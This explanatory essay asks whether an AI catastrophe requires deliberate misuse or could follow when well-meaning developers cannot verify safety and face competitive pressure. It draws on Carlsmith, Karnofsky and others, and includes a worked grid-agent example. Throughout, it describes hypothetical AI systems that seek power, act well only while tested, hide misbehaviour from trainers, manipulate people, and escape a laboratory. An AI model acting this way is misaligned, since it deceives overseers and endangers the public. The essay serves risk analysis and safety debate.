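# Whether an AI catastrophe needs deliberate misuse, or can follow from unverifiable safety and competitive pressure

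## Accident, misuse and structural risk: the terms of the dispute

Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. A terrorist group or a dictator might use a powerful system as a weapon. Some argue that a company that means no harm could also cause a catastrophe by releasing a dangerous system, because it cannot reliably check whether the system is safe and its rivals are close behind. Critics of this argument think a company with such doubts would not release the system, or that releasing it anyway would be misuse.

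In a hypothetical case, a company builds an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) to run electricity grids. The agent passes all the company's tests, and utilities in several countries put it in charge of their networks. Eight months later, during a heatwave, it overloads a group of transmission lines. The failure spreads, tens of millions of people lose power for weeks, and many of them die. Nobody at the company or the utilities wanted this. Most people would call it an accident, even though the description omits why the agent overloaded the lines, what the engineers suspected when they shipped it, and whether another firm was about to sell the utilities something similar.

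### Accident and misuse

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its developers and users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using an AI system for harmful or unethical ends. The blackout falls under accident risk. If a hostile government had instructed the agent to cut the power, the blackout would have fallen under misuse risk.

The technical sense of "accident" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda that used the word for unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. The paper sorts these failures by where the design process went wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its example. The designers may write down the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by switching off its own vision. They may have the right objective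 but find it impractical to check often, so that the robot, which cannot ask about every object on the floor, throws out somebody's phone with the sweet wrappers. Or the objective may be fine but the learning goes wrong, as when the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. None of these failures requires malice or superhuman intelligence. But the paper lists carelessness about the learning process among the causes, so an accident in this original sense could be somebody's fault.

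Earlier the same year, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had paired the two terms while explaining why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, would make the subject a priority. Misuse covered authoritarians and terrorists who gain enormously powerful technologies through AI. Accidents covered systems that pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways, perhaps only in complicated real situations and never in testing. A third heading, "other risks", covered the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and greater inequality, which Karnofsky expected to develop gradually and to be less extreme. He gave competition between developers no heading of its own, but mentioned it under accidents as a reason why institutions might take too few precautions.

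*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse as a prevailing approach in the field. Part of the division's appeal was practical, since each category points to its own remedies and experts. People worried about misuse look to biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can serve as weapons, and discuss reviewing research before publication or limiting access. People worried about accidents look to machine-learning engineers, who can try to make systems easier to inspect and more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

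The distinction between accident and misuse also clears up a common misunderstanding, as the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss). Byrnes wrote that when newcomers hear that AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume that somebody wanted it to, even after many corrections. He wanted to keep some term for catastrophes that nobody wanted.

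Later writers divide the categories more finely. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, split the old accident category into mistakes and misalignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.) A grid agent makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A misaligned system causes harm that it knows, in a very broad sense of "know", its developer did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise reserves "accident" for harm that neither the people nor the system foresaw. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, contrast misalignment directly with misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and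 systemic risks, and counts loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction. The older, broader sense of "accident" covers both mistakes and misalignment, and is the one that matters for the blackout.

Misuse also has a wide and a narrow sense, and the choice between them matters more here. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under that definition, a developer cannot misuse its own system by releasing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse more broadly as people using AI unethically, and treat cases with malicious motives as only the clearest ones. On their account, one could argue that a company misuses a system when it gambles with other people's lives.

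### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the terms "accident" and "misuse" both direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in unintended ways. Policy then targets that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. They argued that the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

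Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the role of Europe's railways in the origins of the First World War. On one prominent reading, the railways helped to bring the war about. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all, in a crisis where many of the decisions were defensive and each side was uncertain about the others. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the example is better as an explanation of the mechanism than as proof that it has ever started a war.

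Structural risk, in the sense Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced, is risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which people make decisions, and that would barely fall if one person acted differently. This second condition separates it from misuse and accidents, since a malicious user with different motives or no access would do much less harm, and a more patient or competent engineer would cause fewer accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

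The test is harder to apply than it looks, as their own example from AI shows. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit at the time.

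The Uber crash would not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on, but that change would not have relieved the pressure on the next team with a similar choice to make. Whether the crash counts as structural therefore depends on whether one considers a single event or the level of risk across many such decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider the level of risk. Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, consider the harm itself and call it structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The Uber crash does not meet this stricter definition.

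The company could have prevented the blackout by waiting if no other firm had a comparable agent. But if a rival would have sold the utilities an equally faulty agent a month later, waiting would have changed little except which firm supplied it.

Some authors treat accident, misuse and structural risk as separate categories. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, classify loss of control over an AI system as an accident risk, an AI arms race as a structural risk, and AI weapons as a misuse risk. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, recommend treating structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On their reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger. That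 reading suits the present dispute better, because the scenario with well-meaning developers involves both a system that misbehaves and pressure to release it quickly.

### Release, misalignment, unverifiability and competitive pressure

Release, or deployment, is when a system leaves testing and can affect the real world. The grid agent is released on the day the utilities connect it to their switches.

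A misaligned system is one that will, in some circumstances it encounters, pursue goals its developers did not intend. An agent trained to keep the number of reported faults low might learn to suppress the reports, much as the cleaning robot learns to switch off its vision. Such an agent can run a grid well for months and pass every test if the circumstances that would trigger the unintended behavior never arise.

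A system's safety is unverifiable when available tests cannot reliably distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. If an agent can recognise a simulated power grid, for example, a safe agent and a dangerous one may both run the simulation perfectly. Some evidence supports this part of the case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk after release. Unverifiability comes in degrees, though, and a test that catches most dangerous systems is useful even if few people would rely on it to protect a power grid.

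Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects from waiting while rivals go ahead. The grid company's managers might want six more months of trials but expect to lose their largest customer to a rival in the third month. Managers who wrongly believe that a rival is close are under the same pressure as managers who are right, because the pressure depends on what they expect.

### Wanting, foreseeing and blame

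People who argue over whether a disaster was an accident often confuse three questions: whether anyone wanted the harm, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether anyone is to blame.

Amodei and colleagues described an accident both as unintended harmful behaviour and as harmful and unexpected results. The difference matters for the Uber crash. Nobody suggests that the engineers wanted a death, but one reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* found it hard to imagine that they did not realise the car would be less safe with its emergency brake off. If that reader is right, the crash was unintended but not altogether unexpected.

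Someone can also intend one harm and cause another. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, considered a person who builds an AI system to become a dictator and then fails to control it. Bensinger would call the result an accident because the builder's aims no longer affect what happens.

Developers can foresee harm to varying degrees. In an interview that the Future of Life Institute (2016) published with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, one speaker wondered whether the law should hold programmers liable for unintended harm from systems that are, almost by design, bound to behave unpredictably. A developer may know that such a system will behave in surprising ways without knowing what harm will result. Between intended harm and unforeseeable accident, lawyers distinguish recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk without wanting the harm,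 from negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed.

The word "accident" is a poor guide to whether anyone is to blame. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, commented under Krueger's post that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. In the same discussion, Olivier Coutu wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Byrnes answered that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had the word in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a catastrophe, including what those involved wanted and knew, and still disagree over whether to call it an accident.

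Nobody wanted the harm in the blackout. Whether anyone foresaw it depends on what the tests could show and how the engineers interpreted their doubts. Blame depends on the same things, and also on whether having a close competitor excuses anything they did.

Some writers, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argue that well-meaning developers could cause a catastrophe by releasing a misaligned system, because they cannot verify that it is safe and expect to lose out if they wait. Critics expect developers to hold back any system whose safety they seriously doubt, so they think a catastrophe would have to come mainly from people who intend harm. Others object that a company that knowingly releases a possibly catastrophic system is already misusing it. Still others, including Krueger, consider the choice between "accident" and "misuse" a false one.

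## The case that well-meaning developers could release a dangerous system

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks why anyone would release an AI agent that will end up seeking power in ways nobody intended. He considers agents that are better than the best people at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. These agents also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what gaining power would let them do. Carlsmith worries that because power helps with almost any goal, an agent whose goals differ from its developers' may try to gain power and then resist attempts to take it back.

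Most of the obvious incentives discourage releasing such an agent. Carlsmith writes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would mostly stop flying, so crashes would not be constant. A firm would have trouble selling cleaning robots that sometimes killed the cat. Safety failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A bad enough AI failure could also kill the people who approved the release and their families.

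Carlsmith concedes that developers will not deliberately release a system that is obviously useless or unruly, and he expects even careless ones to test a system at length first. But he thinks it may be much easier to build a system that does what people want while anyone is checking than one that stays safe in every situation it will meet. The grid company would easily reject an agent that caused blackouts in trials, but it would find it much harder to turn down one that outperformed its best engineers in every trial.

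### How a developer decides

Carlsmith imagines decision-makers at a company or government who have a finished system that is in fact misaligned. They can release it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be dangerous, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case.

Well-meaning developers can misjudge the likelihood that a system is dangerous. They may have poor tools, put too little effort into testing, or reason badly. They may never have seen the relevant kind of failure before. After release, the system may face situations that the tests left out. It may also behave differently when it is being tested.

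The possible gains from releasing a system include profit, power, prestige and the excitement of a discovery. Some are admirable, such as curing a disease, and others are defensive, such as keeping up with a competitor or building the system before someone worse does. A developer can get several of these gains even from a misaligned system, because the system may make money for a year before it causes any harm. Managers may also expect to catch and contain whatever goes wrong. The reasons against release include lost sales, lawsuits, regulation, developers' fear for themselves and their concern for everyone else. Good motives can therefore favor releasing a system as well as withholding it.

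Carlsmith highlights several factors that could tilt this decision towards release. One is that most of the harm would fall on other people, an externality he compares to carbon emissions. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI disaster could hit the decision-makers personally and soon. But a single release may add only a little to the total risk, so each developer can regard its own contribution as minor even as the total becomes large. Carlsmith also does not think fear of death would necessarily prevent a release, since many people have risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery, particularly when they thought the risk was small.

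Competitive pressure can make this worse, because safety work takes time away from making the system more capable. A developer that cuts its trials short also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also race to be first, and he suggests that regulation, liability and market pressure may be what stops them from competing by cutting safety. The risk also grows with the number of developers, since a single overconfident or indifferent one could release a system the others would have held back.

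### Useful systems and systems that hide their faults

Carlsmith thinks people will release misaligned systems largely because the systems will be so useful. To illustrate, he imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. In return for food and entertainment, the chimps will design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning military and political strategies. But they do not care about being helpful, and would seize power if that got them more food.

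When a new pandemic starts, people face strong pressure to let the chimps design the vaccine. Senate candidates who take the chimps' advice beat those who refuse it. Businesses and armies are in the same position. As people use the chimps for more things, the chimps get opportunities they never had in the laboratory, and some of those opportunities reward taking power.

The analogy is about what people would do with chimps that would seize power if they could. It assumes the chimps are like that, so it gives no evidence that AI systems will be. Carlsmith thinks some people would use the chimps even if they knew or strongly suspected the danger, because pandemics, rival nations and trillions of dollars feel more pressing than a risk that sounds like science fiction.

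A misaligned system could also deceive its developers. If it can work out that behaving well in tests leads to release, and that release would give it more means to pursue its goals, it has a reason to behave well in tests, whatever it would do later. Something similar can happen without any intelligence. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs to make them harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, which let them sometimes pass the test.

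Ofria found out what was happening, and developers will also be looking for deception. Carlsmith expects crude forms of it to appear in weaker systems first, but he doubts whether success in dealing with those would carry over to more capable systems. Parents who can spot a child's lies may still miss the lies of an adult much cleverer than they are.

### The argument as premises

Carlsmith's full argument has six premises and continues to existential catastrophe. The part about release can be set out more finely:

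1. Developers will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so.
2. It will be much easier to build an agent that is useful and well behaved in tests than one that is safe in every situation it will meet.
3. The available tests will not reliably show which of the two a developer has built.
4. Release will offer large benefits to the people who decide on it, waiting will cost them something, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.
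5. Many developers, who differ in caution and judgement, will face this decision.
6. So some of them will release a misaligned agent without wanting the harm it causes.
7. Some of the released agents will meet situations in which they seek power and do great damage.

Nothing in the list requires malice. Even if everything in it happened, catastrophe might not follow, because people could notice the misbehaviour and shut the agents down in time. Carlsmith calls this "correction" and thinks it might well succeed.

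In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises for the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier ones held. He put 65% on such agents becoming possible and affordable to build, 80% on strong incentives to build them, and 40% on safe agents being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to release. He put 65% on released agents doing more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, 40% on this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and 95% on that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

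Carlsmith's estimates for the two premises closest to the release decision, 40% and 65%, multiply to 26%, so he thought a trillion-dollar failure by this route was much less likely than not, even if people could build these agents and wanted them. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and early failures to serve as warnings. He also considered successful deception a fairly specific behaviour that only some systems would have a reason for.

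Carlsmith wrote that his overall estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought that the step-by-step form biased the estimate downwards because it leads readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, rather than how likely it is that no developer anywhere will release one that does. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He was joining Anthropic anyway, and thought there might come a time when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally.

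### How repairs can hide a problem

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) describes how a whole industry might reach this point through years of sensible-looking fixes. He uses the story to illustrate what could happen if people prepare little for the risks, and leaves most of the arguments to other essays.

The story begins with customer-service chatbots that give false information, explain how to do illegal things or insult people. Companies deliberately provoke this behaviour, penalise it in training and reward better answers, and the problems become much rarer. Some observers conclude that market pressure is enough to ensure safety, because nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

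Later, AI systems do much of the scientific research and take on open-ended tasks such as finding ways to make money. Some fake data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one. Others break into bank accounts or manipulate the people who train them. The companies apply the same remedy, and the incidents become rarer again. But trainers can only penalise what they detect. A system penalised for every theft they notice may learn not to steal, or it may learn to steal only when nobody will find out, and the number of known thefts falls either way. Carlsmith likewise points out that a penalty for lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people would catch.

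An AI system might seem safe because it hides its bad behavior well. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he concealed his doping so well. Karnofsky also describes the King Lear problem, named after the king whose daughters were loving while he was deciding what to leave them and contemptuous once they had it. An AI system might likewise behave well while people can still switch it off and badly when they no longer can. Developers have no straightforward way to test for this, because they are in control during any test they run.

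Partway through the story, two employees at an AI company argue about whether to build a model ten times larger than any before it. One points to a chart where dangerous incidents become rarer as models become more powerful, and infers that a large enough model would cause none. The other replies that the chart would look the same if the models were getting better at avoiding detection, and says the company should show that the risk is low before going further. The first answers that every way of showing this is slow, expensive and speculative, and that a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. They can't verify which reading of the chart is right, so their decision comes down to competition. Jakub Pachocki, a senior figure at OpenAI whom Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, shares the second employee's worry. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to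 keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

By the story's last stage, plenty of people can see the danger, so the plot depends on them carrying on despite strong warnings. AI systems at a bank disable its security so that another AI can rob it, and a party that many people suspect is manipulated by AI systems takes over a small country. Researchers have learned to read the internal workings of AI systems well enough to find signs that many of them seek power, but others dispute the readings. Many people call for a halt but fail to get one, because others fear falling behind rival countries and events are moving too fast.

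One reader, commenting on the essay, objected that people would notice much sooner, because self-driving cars that crash attract attention and a bank that has lost money calls the police. The reader also suggested having one part of a system propose plans and letting a person decide which to carry out, so that somebody who asked for ways to make money could reject any that involved theft.

Karnofsky replied that people often fail to notice such things in each other. Programmers cut corners and leave faults that surface much later, if ever, and officials can seem loyal while they plot a coup. He saw some hope in separating a system's plans from its actions, but expected this to be slower than letting the system act, so the temptation to skip it would grow as systems became more reliable. The reader answered that the programmer and the plotter are very different, because a fault in a website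 may survive only because nobody opened the page on a large screen, while a plotter has to know what to keep secret and from whom. The reader thought training on human feedback would not produce that ability by accident, and that developers who built it in deliberately would add safeguards. Karnofsky thought the ability would probably come with harder tasks.

This disagreement is the more important one, because ordinary faults tend to show up with use, while a system that plans around its overseers might go undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, which gives Karnofsky some support. But recognising a test is much easier than planning a coup, so the reader's distinction still matters.

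### A worked release decision

Some invented numbers for the grid company show how the premises fit together. Suppose one in ten agents built by its methods is dangerous, and a dangerous agent always causes a disaster once the company releases it. The company's tests pass 95% of safe agents and half of the dangerous ones.

Out of 1,000 such agents, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The tests are passed by 855 of the safe agents and 50 of the dangerous ones. An agent that passes therefore still has a 5.5% chance of being dangerous (50 out of 905), roughly half the 10% chance before testing.

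Releasing the agent brings the company a gain of 1, while a disaster would mean a loss of 10 for the company and 100 for society as a whole. If the agent passes its tests, the chance of disaster is 0.055, so the company can expect 1 − (0.055 × 10), or about 0.45, from releasing it. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the company has no rival, because it can run more trials and make the sale a little later. If a rival is about to take its largest customer, waiting is worth only 0.2. The company therefore releases the agent only when it faces the rival, even though its managers have the same tests, beliefs and values in both cases.

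More generally, let G be the gain from release, L the developer's own loss in a disaster, W the value of waiting, and p the chance that the agent is dangerous. The developer releases when G − pL is greater than W, or equivalently when p is less than (G − W) / L. For the grid company, this threshold is 4% when it is alone and 8% when a rival is close. The actual risk is 5.5%, so the company waits when it is alone and releases when a rival is close.

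| Case | Chance of danger after a pass | Value of releasing | Value of waiting | Choice | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 5.5% | 0.45 | 0.6 | Wait | None from this agent |
| Rival close | 5.5% | 0.45 | 0.2 | Release | 5.5 |
| No rival, disaster costs the company only 5 | 5.5% | 0.72 | 0.6 | Release | 5.5 |
| Only 1% of dangerous agents pass | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.6 or 0.2 | Release | 0.1 |

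In the third case, the company has no competitors but can leave more of the damage to others, perhaps through bankruptcy or a cap on its liability. This might reduce its own loss from 10 to 5, and it would then accept a risk of up to 8%. If it counted society's whole loss of 100 as its own, it would accept at most 0.4%.

Better tests change the outcome most, even if nobody's motives improve and the rival remains. If only 1% of dangerous agents pass, 1 dangerous agent gets through alongside 855 safe ones, and the chance that a passing agent is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. The company releases with or without a rival, and it is right to, because the expected loss to society is much smaller than the gain.

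A mediocre test can be worse than none. Without a test, the company would face the original 10% risk, which is more than it will accept even with a rival close behind, so it would wait. The test that misses half the dangerous agents lowers the risk just enough for the company to release.

The company might also be wrong about how well its tests work. If dangerous agents have learned to pass as often as safe ones, the risk is still 10% after a pass. Managers who know this will wait, but those who still think the test catches half of the dangerous agents will estimate the risk at 5.5% and, with a rival close behind, release the agent.

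### What unverifiability and competition each contribute

Even without a race, being unable to verify safety can lead developers to release a dangerous system, but only if they are also overconfident or can leave most of the damage to others. Managers without rivals wait if they understand how weak their tests are and would bear a large share of the damage. Overconfident managers might put the risk at 2% when it is really 5.5%, and so release the system by honest mistake, with no wish to gamble.

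A race gives a different result if tests always show which agents are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous one would then be worth 1 − 10, or −9, to the grid company, so it would rather lose the customer. A developer would release a dangerous agent only if the disaster would do it very little harm or if it expected something worse from waiting, as a government losing a war might. Because it would know the agent was dangerous, the release would be at least knowing risk-taking, not an honest mistake. People who use Carlsmith's chimpanzees while knowing what they are like are in much the same position.

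When both are present, the argument depends least on developers having bad character. In the second case in the table, the grid company estimates the risk correctly and stands to lose ten times what it could gain, but still releases the agent because waiting has become worth so little. Its managers don't need to be greedy, deluded or unusually reckless to do this, though they are not innocent, since they know there is about a one in eighteen chance of disaster and that most of the harm would fall on other people.

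Even managers who cared about society as much as about the company might release the agent. Suppose a rival is certain to sell the utilities an equally risky agent if the company waits. Society then faces an expected loss of 5.5 whether or not the company releases. Waiting brings the company 0.2, for a total of −5.3, while releasing brings it 1, for a total of −4.5. On these numbers, the managers should release if they are more than about 86% sure that the rival would sell its agent if they waited. The employee in Karnofsky's story makes this argument, saying that a less cautious company will go ahead anyway.

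The calculation assumes that the company's agent would replace the rival's rather than add a second danger, and that stopping would change only who makes the sale. Karnofsky does not take the second assumption for granted. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, quoted in a reader's comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he considered a developer that could not tell whether its AI was able and inclined to take over the world. For him, the big question was what a pause would accomplish. A public stop might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or people might laugh at it and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement and would not name a level of capability at which he would always stop.

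In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes progress in making systems safe from the ability to evaluate their risks and to hold back development. For the grid company, safety progress would mean that fewer than one in ten of its agents were dangerous, and better risk evaluation would mean that fewer of the dangerous agents passed. Restraint that also bound the rival would raise the value of waiting back towards 0.6. Any of these could be enough to prevent the release.

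### Release without a decision

In the cases discussed so far, somebody decided to release the system. Carlsmith uses "unintentional deployment" for cases in which a system that developers meant to keep in training or testing gains influence on the real world. For instance, the grid agent might find an open connection from its simulator to a live control network and start switching real lines.

A system can escape from a laboratory even if it is too useless or unruly for its developer to knowingly sell. Carlsmith's six premises leave these cases out, which is one reason he calls the probability he derived from them a lower bound. He still thinks deliberate release is the main risk. Developers can generally control a system better during testing than afterwards, and some of their tests will aim to provoke misbehaviour while they can still stop it.

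The boundary between testing and release is also not always clear. Developers often give a few users access first and more users later. Some systems may keep learning after people start using them. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed even if it affects the world only through people who follow its instructions. By that definition, a grid agent that had never operated a switch itself would already be deployed if the utilities' engineers were acting on its advice.

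Holding a system back for more testing also carries risk. Suppose six more months of trials gave the grid agent a 2% chance of escaping and causing a disaster. Even without a rival, the value of waiting to the company would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, slightly less than the 0.45 it expects from release. The company would then prefer to release, although the 5.5% chance of disaster from release is much worse for everyone else than the 2% chance from waiting.

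## The case that developers would hold a dangerous system back

Critics of Carlsmith's argument can accept that a dangerous agent might pass its tests, but they doubt that a company with a lot to lose would then put the agent in charge of a power grid, or that everyone else would let the company do so. Some expect commercial self-interest to prevent this, and some point to the many chances people would have to step in. Others think AI does serious harm only when people behave badly or foolishly, so the solution is to change how people behave.

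### Commercial reasons for caution

Carlsmith's own examples of the cleaning robots and the 737 MAX support the commercial case for caution. He also expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common. They may even be too safe, because a car slightly better than a human driver would already save lives, but firms may keep it off the roads until it is much better. If AI developers behave like that, they will release useful systems later than they should and will rarely release dangerous ones.

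The record of self-driving cars gives this case some support. Freethought Blogs' *How safe are self-driving cars?* (2023) recounts how regulators responded to a string of public malfunctions and accidents at Cruise, which had carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco since 2021. In October 2023, federal regulators opened an investigation into its fleet of nearly 600 cars, and a week later California suspended its driverless service. Its rival Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo recalled the software voluntarily, though officials in Austin, Texas, reported further incidents after an earlier update.

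In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, with people and organisations mostly keeping control of it. For accidents with civilian AI, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than the usual one, nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build power stations as they had raced to build weapons. People living near reactors bore the risk, and in many countries they turned against the industry. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds their objection that discussions of alignment assume AI systems will act on their own where the stakes are high, which is not how people deploy safety-critical systems. On this view, the grid example starts from a false assumption, because the utilities would have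 kept their engineers in control of the grid.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both the claim that fear of accidents will slow adoption and the claim that human control is enough when the system is not aligned. The nuclear comparison also works best for a danger that neighbours can recognise in advance. People knew that a reactor could melt down, whereas a grid agent with a spotless record gives them nothing to protest about.

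Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the market may discourage the most dangerous designs. A system that pursues one goal by whatever means work best is hard to use without great damage unless its user can specify the goal perfectly. It would also cause plenty of small, unwelcome surprises, so buyers should prefer something more limited and predictable, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who improvise for the good of the company. Grace expects this preference to keep systems well short of pursuing a goal single-mindedly. But she also expects them to have more independence than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the buyer.

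Leopold Aschenbrenner took the commercial argument further in 2023. He argued that even people who mainly want to beat China to AGI or build impressive products should want to solve alignment, because they probably won't be able to deploy their systems until they do. He asked whether anyone would let a company release a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and compared this to a drug application with a similar risk. His precedent was Covid-19. American society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February 2020, but the country was in lockdown a few weeks later. He expected the response to AGI to be as clumsy and intense, with pressure from journalists, employees, boards and the national security establishment. He thought the response might be too cautious, but admitted that it might also achieve nothing.

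Whether developers would hold a dangerous system back depends heavily on what people do when the evidence is unclear. Aschenbrenner thought that the safety of superhuman systems would stay ambiguous until very late, and that nobody who asked whether such a system would go haywire would be satisfied with "probably not". That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. Drug companies carry this burden by law, because they cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it. Makers of most other products can sell them until somebody shows that they are harmful. If AI companies work under that rule, they can release a system while its safety is still in doubt.

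Developers may also see little reason to doubt that a system is safe. As in Karnofsky's story, they may fix the faults that put customers off and mistake this for solving the whole problem. A company could therefore respond to every incentive Aschenbrenner describes and still release an agent like the one in the blackout.

### The dangerous valley

Commercial incentives push a developer to make its system safe enough to sell, which may not be safe enough for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the range between these two levels a dangerous valley. If a system is very badly aligned, disaster is so likely that even a selfish developer would not release it. If it is very well aligned, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe from accidents. In the valley, the risk is low enough for the developer to profit from release but too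 high for society to benefit, because so much of the harm would fall on others. Safety research that improves a badly aligned system only enough to reach the valley therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer would then release it.

The grid company would accept a risk of up to 4%, but if it counted society's whole loss, it would accept at most 0.4%. The valley is the range between these two limits. A close rival widens it by raising the company's actual limit to 8%.

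| Chance that the agent is dangerous | Company's choice without a rival | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait | None from this agent |
| 3% | Release | 3 |
| 0.2% | Release | 0.2 |

Suppose the company's engineers reduce the risk from 10% to 3%. The agent is now more than three times safer, but the company releases it, so society's expected loss rises from 0 to 3, well above the gain of 1 from the release. The engineers would have to reduce the risk to about 0.2% before releasing the agent was worthwhile for everyone.

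This calculation assumes the company knows the risk. Guest and colleagues make roughly the same assumption, but they point out that a developer can also enter the valley unknowingly if it overrates its safety techniques. They add that the valley is a problem for anyone who influences the decision, including regulators and members of the public who pressure a company. It can also appear before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that might be dangerous even in the laboratory.

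The valley narrows when the harm is large enough to kill the managers and their families, because the company's own loss is then enormous. A sceptic might argue that it closes entirely, but a manager who cares only about his own household still ignores nearly everyone who would die. The argument also doesn't cover smaller disasters. The people who approved the grid agent, for example, may live in a country that didn't lose power.

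Losing customers does not always ruin a careless company either. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and the crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies were under pressure to bring good products to market sooner and more cheaply than their competitors, and both are still among the largest companies in their industries.

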